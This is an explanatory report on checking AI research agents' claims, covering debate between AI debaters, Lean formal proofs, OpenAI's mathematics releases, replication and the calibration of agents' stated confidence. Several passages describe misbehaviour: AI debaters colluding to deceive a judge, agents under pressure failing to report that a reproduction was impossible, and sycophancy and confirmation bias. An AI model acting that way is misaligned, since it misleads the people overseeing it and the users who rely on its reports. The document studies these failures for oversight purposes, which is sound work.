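In a debate, two AI agents argue for opposing answers, and a judge who may know less than either reads the transcript and decides who is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), they proved that a judge with polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. Polynomial time means the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way but with no limit on time. Most computer scientists believe that these include problems too hard for the judge to solve alone.

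For example, suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of a million numbers. One states a total and must also state the total of each half. If the total is wrong, either the halves don't add up to it or at least one half's total is also wrong, and the opponent points out the error. If the error is in a half, they split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up.

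Research questions rarely divide this neatly, and real debaters miss good arguments. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced agents might also collaborate to deceive the judge. Even honest opponents can miss the same flaw, which is likely when both run on the same model.

Experiments often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested both on factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. With debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time. AI judges told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

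Debate doesn't help every judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and over 40 with language models. In one set-up, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = 0.044) but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = 0.068). Each result is weak evidence on its own, because about two in 40 experiments would give a p-value below 0.05 even if debate made no difference. Still, developers can't assume that debate will make a weak model a better judge, and should test the intended judge on questions with known answers.

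*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to debate. It compares debate with consultancy, and with showing the judge only the answer, on tasks whose answers can be verified. Differences in the tasks and models may explain why the two papers' findings differ. The May paper reviews earlier experiments in which debate could beat consultancy when the debaters had read a passage hidden from the judge. The debaters brought the relevant evidence to the judge's attention. Gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic.

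This pattern suggests that debate could help with research when the user has read far less than the agent, which is usually the case. An opponent could quote a trial that the report left out, and software could confirm that the quotation is real. Debate will probably help less when everyone can see the evidence and the hard part is working out what follows from it.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

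A reader can trust that a formal theorem is true if Lean accepts its proof and the code contains no added axioms and no "sorry", Lean's keyword for a missing step. But a proof checker can't establish that the formal theorem means the same as the one in the paper, or that the written argument is correct.

*FaithSieve* (2026) explains how a valid formal proof can hide a faulty written one. Suppose a paper derives b from a, and then c from b. A capable prover may prove c from a in another way, and Lean will accept that proof even if the paper's step from a to b is wrong.

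Bastounis and colleagues give an example with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately false proof of this factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). It also claims that both factors are nonnegative, although x − 1 is negative when x is below 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, GPT-6 Astra returned a valid proof that used the correct factors. Lean accepted that proof, even though the original argument was wrong.

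The same thing can happen in research mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether smooth fluid flow can break down, and published both a written proof and a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two differ. For example, the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of a certain function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Another bound has a different form in Lean and a substantially different proof.

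They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Readers can therefore rely on the Lean version to know whether the theorem is true, but not to use the bound with m + 4 derivatives in other work, because Lean checked only the weaker bound.

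Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can always translate mathematical text faithfully. They show that resolving its ambiguities is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever finish), which no algorithm can solve. This limit applies to handling every possible text, so people can still check a particular paper. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) makes that easier by listing each hypothesis of a Lean theorem beside the assumption in the paper that it represents. The paper's author can then confirm the match without reading the Lean proof. On one paper about neural causal models, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, though neither was a main result.

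### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs.

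OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

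Three withdrawals out of 722 is only 0.4%, but one day wasn't enough for mathematicians to read most of the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

Many of the other complaints concern things that Lean doesn't check. One mathematician couldn't understand the manuscript on a problem he knew well. Readers may accept a theorem because Lean has verified it, but they can't learn a new method from an explanation they can't follow. Lean also doesn't check whether a manuscript credits earlier work. When OpenAI published ten earlier results in August 2026, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used existing ideas without properly citing them. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought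 the October manuscripts he looked at were better at giving credit.

Checkers also need access to the proof. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, so other mathematicians can't yet test the claim.

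### Rerunning, reanalysing and collecting new data

Claims about the world need a different kind of check. "Replication" can mean several procedures, which catch different errors.

| Procedure | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the original code on the original data | Invented numbers, missing files | Bugs, a misleading choice of analysis |
| Write a new analysis of the same data | Bugs, dependence on one choice of method | Chance patterns in the sample, unmeasured confounders |
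| Repeat the study with new data | Chance findings | Flaws in the study's design |
| Run an experiment that assigns the treatment at random | Confounding | Errors in measuring the outcome |

The vitamin D analyses that Fa and Culjak commissioned illustrate the first two rows. Rerunning the code of the agent that found an association should give the same numbers, which would confirm that the agent hadn't invented them but would add no evidence about vitamin D. The other agent analyzed the same survey and found no association, which shows that the result depends on the method. Neither check can show whether taking vitamin D improves mood, which would require a trial.

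Agents can rerun analyses, but their instructions shouldn't ask for a particular answer. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, pressure to confirm a result made agents less likely to recognise when a reproduction was impossible because data or code was missing.

New data can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose half of an agent's significant findings are real, and a replication has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 2.5% chance of confirming a false one. A successful replication then raises the probability that a finding is real from 50% to 97%, and a failed one lowers it to 17%.

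A replication has to be large enough to detect the effect. If the original result barely reached p = 0.05, a new study of the same size has only about a 50% chance of detecting it, even if the original estimate was right. A failed replication then leaves a 34% chance that the finding is real. Selected findings also tend to be overestimates, so the chance of detecting the effect is often lower. Fa and Culjak cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's view that no single experiment is enough, however significant its result.

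They expect agents with access to automated laboratories to eventually run such experiments themselves. The results would be more independent of the agent's claim if another person or system controlled the design and reported every trial.

Claims about an agent's methods need replication too. OpenAI says nearly all of the 722 papers came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland recommends treating such claims as unverified until other people can run the model. Without access to the model, people outside OpenAI can check a published Lean proof but can't measure how often the same prompt would work.

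### What each check costs

Rerunning code usually takes less compute than other checks, because the code runs in far less time than the agent took to choose the analysis. The compute a critic needs depends on how much of the original work it repeats. A critic that tests three objections to a finished analysis may need a few per cent of the compute used in the original run, but one that rereads every source needs about as much as the original run. A debate in which both opponents read everything needs about twice that amount, plus the judge's compute.

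Writing formal proofs has become much faster. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) recalls that it was extremely tedious until recently, and quotes a 2005 estimate of about one working week for each page of an undergraduate textbook. At that rate, a person would need over two years to formalise OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, which has more than 120 pages. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified the result in 17 hours. Finding the proof had taken 88 hours, about 130 billion output tokens and around 10,000 agents working at once. Formalising the proof in Lean therefore added about a fifth to the elapsed time, though OpenAI gives no token count for it.

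Expert time hasn't become cheaper in the same way. Bastounis and colleagues say that comparing the written and formal proofs by hand is highly time-consuming. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find its ten August results cost roughly $2,000, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. At $100 an hour, that would pay for 20 hours of expert reading, and the manuscript was nearly 250 pages long. The average result in the October release used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but if a referee needed one week for each of the 722 manuscripts, reading them all would take about 15 working years.

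Collecting new data can take far more time and money than proposing a claim, and extra computation may not speed it up. A trial that follows patients for two years takes at least two years, even if an agent proposed the hypothesis in a minute. Quicker, cheaper checks are therefore most useful for deciding which claims to test. Suppose an agent proposes 100 claims, of which 20 are true, and a critic rejects 80% of the false ones. If the critic never rejects a true claim, 36 claims remain to be tested. If it also rejects a tenth of the true claims, 34 remain, but two true claims are never tested.

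## Keeping stated confidence honest as the budget grows

Even after an agent has run every check its budget allows, some of its claims will be wrong, so it should state how confident it is in each one. A larger budget can make that confidence harder to judge accurately, because longer arguments, more sources and more samples that agree may raise the agent's confidence faster than its accuracy.

### Measuring calibration

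Suppose an agent gave each of 100 claims a confidence of 60%, 80% or 95%, and somebody has since checked them all.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 10 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 15 points |

Plotting the share correct against the stated confidence gives a reliability curve. This agent is overconfident, so its curve lies below the diagonal that a perfectly calibrated agent's curve would follow. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and share correct, weighted by the number of claims in each row. Here it is 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 15, or 12 points.

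The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and this agent scores 0.217. If it had given every claim 68%, its overall share correct, it would have scored 0.218 with an ECE of zero, but readers could not have told which claims to doubt. Confidence therefore also has to discriminate, meaning it should be higher for correct claims than for wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a random correct claim has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.65 for the agent in the table and 0.5 for one that always says 68%.

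The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, so an agent gets its best expected score only by stating its actual confidence. If a claim has probability r of being correct and the agent states p, the expected score is (p − r)² + r(1 − r), which is lowest, and so best, when p equals r. Expected calibration error lacks this property and depends on how the evaluator groups the claims. In a group of only two claims at 80%, a perfectly calibrated agent would show an average gap of 26 points between its stated confidence and its accuracy. Measuring calibration therefore takes many claims with known answers, usually far more than one report contains.

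### Ten samples that agree

A developer might ask a model the same question ten times and use the share of matching answers as its confidence. This can overstate confidence, because a model can be consistently wrong. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers. For 70% of them, the model gives the right answer 95% of the time. It has a misconception about the other 30% and gives the wrong answer 95% of the time. All ten samples agree about 60% of the time in both groups, so a unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time. It would be right 99.95% of the time if the samples were independent and had the same overall accuracy of 68%. As with majority voting, drawing more samples wouldn't fix this.

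*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of confidence on finished agent runs from three benchmarks. Qwen-3.8 27B read each run and judged ten times whether the agent had succeeded. Using the share of "true" verdicts as the confidence gave an ECE of 24 to 45 points, depending on the benchmark. Asking the same model once for a percentage gave 18 to 49 points, so the extra calls brought no clear improvement.

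### The martingale test

Researchers can detect some kinds of bias without knowing the right answers, because a rational reasoner's expected future probability equals its present one. Suppose an agent gives a drug a 60% chance of working and is about to read a trial. The trial has a 90% chance of a positive result if the drug works and a 40% chance if it doesn't, so the agent should expect a 70% chance of a positive result. A positive result would raise its probability that the drug works to 77%, and a negative one would lower it to 20%. The average of these, weighted by how likely each result is, is the original 60%. An agent that expects to reach 70% after another hour of thinking should move to 70% now.

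A sequence with this property is a martingale. He, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test for it by fitting a line to many pairs of earlier and later probabilities:

later − earlier = a + M × earlier + error.

If M is positive, high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, or at least rise less. He et al. call this belief entrenchment. With M at 0.1, the change in a belief that starts at 80% is on average 6 points higher than the change in one that starts at 20%.

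The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, arguments from the online forum r/ChangeMyView and decisions about conference papers. A judge model read the reasoning and estimated the tested model's belief at each step. When models reasoned alone, the score M was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.086 for conference papers and 0.103 for forum arguments. Telling the models to think critically barely changed the overall average (0.072, compared with 0.075 without instructions). When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

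Among the forecasting set-ups, those with scores further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores. This is consistent with entrenchment reducing accuracy, but a correlation can't establish the cause. A positive M shows that the early and late probabilities are inconsistent with each other, but not which are wrong. For example, a model that starts too cautiously and ends well calibrated has a positive M. M also doesn't detect a drift that affects every belief equally. If all probabilities rise by 10 points, M is zero, and only the constant a shows the drift.

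He and colleagues tested models that couldn't search for evidence, and they didn't systematically examine reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. The scores may therefore not apply to a current research agent. However, a developer can run the same test on an agent by recording its probabilities at regular intervals.

### Overreacting to evidence and challenges

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Igoe, Grand and colleagues at Edison Scientific, the company behind Kosmos, tested how newer models respond to outside evidence. They gave the models biological hypotheses, such as that a drug lowers a gene's activity in a certain line of cancer cells, and then revealed up to 16 results from related experiments. Direct experiments had supported half of the hypotheses.

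Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave higher probabilities to supported hypotheses than to unsupported ones, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737. But their Brier scores weren't significantly better than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. Their probabilities were too low overall.

The models also changed their probabilities too much after each result. Igoe and colleagues measured each change in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and compared it with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported. In this comparison, a slope of 1 means the changes are the right size, and a lower slope means they are too large. The slope was below 1 for every model, and lowest, at 0.13, for the open model Qwen3 answering without reasoning. With that slope, a result that moves the model from 50% to 80% should move it only to about 54%.

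This is consistent with the finding on entrenchment, because a model can become surer of its view while it reasons alone and still revise it too much when someone shows it a new result.

Stuhlmüller describes similar instability from his experience at Elicit. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a model might give a clinical trial a 30% chance of failing, then change its answer after almost any challenge, such as a reminder of how often trials fail. An expert would usually say they had already considered this. He reports no measurements, says models are improving, and can't predict which challenges will move them. An agent could test its conclusion by responding to challenges from both sides that add no new information. If its estimate moves from 30% to 45% after one challenge and to 20% after another, the report should give a range of 20% to 45%.

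### Does more reasoning or search improve calibration?

The evidence on whether more reasoning improves calibration is mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions written for the benchmark. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with standard effort, and was 0.121 with high effort. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so this improvement doesn't show that calibration got better.

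Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident as its thinking budget grew. They gave models statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports and asked them to predict the confidence level, from low to very high, that scientists had assigned to each. This tests whether a model can judge how well established a statement is, which is related to calibration but differs from knowing when its own answers are wrong. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, also argue that long reasoning causes overconfidence, but in their small test of Llama-3.1-8B, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 10.4 points with light reasoning to 1.5 with heavy reasoning.

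Search had a much larger effect in the climate test. Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed the right confidence level for 48.7% of statements without search and 89.3% with it. However, the reports are online and print the level beside each statement, so the model may have looked up the answers. The result is weak evidence that search improves calibration on questions nobody has answered yet.

Among newer models, King and colleagues found that more reasoning effort didn't fix the overconfidence of a model asked for a single percentage. Igoe and colleagues found that reasoning improved Qwen3's probabilities before calibration training, but afterwards the version that answered immediately did slightly better than the one that reasoned first. None of these tests gave a model days to work on one question, so they don't show how calibration changes at a research agent's largest budgets.

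### Training for calibration

Developers can train a model to state honest probabilities by rewarding it with a proper scoring rule. Igoe and colleagues gave Qwen3 a reward of 1 − (p − y)² for each hypothesis, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if experiments supported the hypothesis and 0 if not. The resulting models, called Ibis0, had a smoothed expected calibration error of about 3 points. Another version, which outputs a probability directly instead of writing it as text, had a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.820, better than either frontier model tested.

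When Igoe and colleagues trained this second version on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it stayed calibrated but lost much of its ability to tell supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. They acknowledge that even the calibration may not carry over to real research, because half of the hypotheses in every area were supported. A model could have learned to centre its probabilities on 50%, which would make it overconfident if only a tenth of an agent's hypotheses were true.

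Better probabilities can also help an agent decide how to use its budget. Software can simulate the outcomes of each possible experiment, query the model on how each outcome would change its belief, and choose the experiment expected to reduce uncertainty the most. With Ibis0, the first experiment chosen this way reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits, compared with at most 0.062 bits when a model picked one directly and 0.023 bits for a random choice. This comparison favours the simulation method because an Ibis0 model also measured the uncertainty. When Igoe and colleagues measured belief in the correct answer instead, the method was only slightly better than letting Claude Opus 5 choose. Training did not improve Ibis0's results when it picked an experiment directly, so the benefit came from software that used its probabilities explicitly.

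### When to abstain

A calibrated agent can apply the break-even rule for sampled answers directly to its own confidence. If the penalty for a wrong answer is four times the reward for a right one, the agent should abstain when its confidence is below 80%. An overconfident agent that follows this rule will answer too often.

King and colleagues use a score that averages over all possible penalties for a wrong answer. At confidence c, a correct answer scores c and a wrong one scores c + ln(1 − c). A wrong answer loses about 0.2 points at 50% confidence, 1.4 at 90% and 3.6 at 99%. Always abstaining scores zero. When GPT-5.6 Sol gave a single percentage for each agent run, it scored −0.04, −2.48 and −2.17 on the three benchmarks. Averaged over these penalties, a user who relied on its confidence would have done worse than one who rejected every run.

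Models can recognise some questions that they have no way to answer. *ConfidenceBench* includes questions such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day, and models usually gave 25% confidence on these, as if guessing among four options. But the paper also cites results from AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark of unanswerable questions, showing that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining. In research, it is often less obvious that the available evidence can't settle a question.

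### Seven failures of truth-seeking

An agent can state calibrated probabilities and still avoid a difficult question or tell the user what they want to hear. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from Anthropic's AI safety fellowship, identifies seven such failures and tries to measure each one.

| Failure | Proposed measure |
|---|---|
| Hiding conceptual confusion | A judge model that uses debate |
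| Putting acceptability before truth | The same judge |
| Repeating common wisdom | The same judge |
| Confirmation bias | The martingale test |
| Sycophancy during reasoning | Whether a user's support for a false answer makes the model omit opposing points |
| Inconsistent beliefs | How well another model can predict an answer from the model's other answers |
| Claims too vague to test | Whether an answer helps another model predict facts found by web search |

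The first six measures passed initial checks. For example, the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.595 on difficult conceptual questions. The evidence for the consistency measure is weaker, because the researchers validated it against LMArena, a ranking based on which answers users prefer. The seventh measure failed because its results varied with the predicting model and did not correlate with the LMArena ranking.

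Training a model to avoid one failure rarely helped with another, and was useless or harmful in about half of the tests. Rewarding a good Brier score improved forecasts and reduced the tendency to put acceptability first. Rewarding models for covering the considerations in human answers helped with several failures, but doing both kinds of training in sequence worked poorly. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, was the only single intervention the researchers found that worked robustly across the failures.

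Even a good system prompt helped only to a limited extent. Forecasting Brier scores, averaged over eight models, ranged from 0.215 to 0.235 depending on the prompt, compared with 0.15 for a human crowd. Prompts that improved forecasting did not tend to improve decisions about academic papers. The researchers describe the study as stage-setting and warn against treating it as conclusive.

### From claims to a conclusion

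A conclusion often depends on several claims all being true. If it depends on three independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

Without independence, the probability can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It is 90% if the claims always fail together, for example because all three depend on the same dataset. It is 70% if no two claims ever fail together, because the three separate 10% chances of failure then add up to 30%. In general, if m claims have probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the chance that all are true lies between

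max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) and the smallest pᵢ.

If a conclusion needs ten claims to be true and each has a 90% probability, the probability that all ten are true is between 0% and 90%, and it is 35% if the claims are independent. A long report can therefore contain mostly reliable claims and still reach an unreliable conclusion. If any one claim is enough to support the conclusion, three claims at 90% give it between 90% and 100% support, and 99.9% if they are independent.

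King and colleagues' software estimates the probability that an agent completed its task. It splits "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims, links each to evidence from the run, asks a model for a separate probability for each claim, and multiplies the probabilities. With Qwen-3.8 27B, this reduced the ECE from 18, 49 and 41 points to 9, 13 and 11 on the three benchmarks. On separate development data, multiplication gave an ECE of 10 points, compared with 35 when the model saw the same claims and evidence but gave one overall percentage.

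Multiplying probabilities lowers the overall confidence unless every claim is certain, so some of this improvement may come simply from reducing an overconfident model's numbers. On SWE-bench Verified, multiplication was worse than a single percentage at telling successes from failures (AUROC 0.57 versus 0.66). King and colleagues report that their gains remained after they rescaled the confidence scores, so lower numbers may not fully explain the gains.

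An agent's report should give the range for its conclusion and say which claims share a source. If the agent chose a claim because it scored best among many candidates, it should first correct that claim's probability for selection. The reasoning that connects the claims also needs its own probability. When the three claims are each 90% likely to be true and the reasoning is 80% likely to be sound, the argument is 58% likely to hold if all four are independent, and between 50% and 80% likely otherwise.
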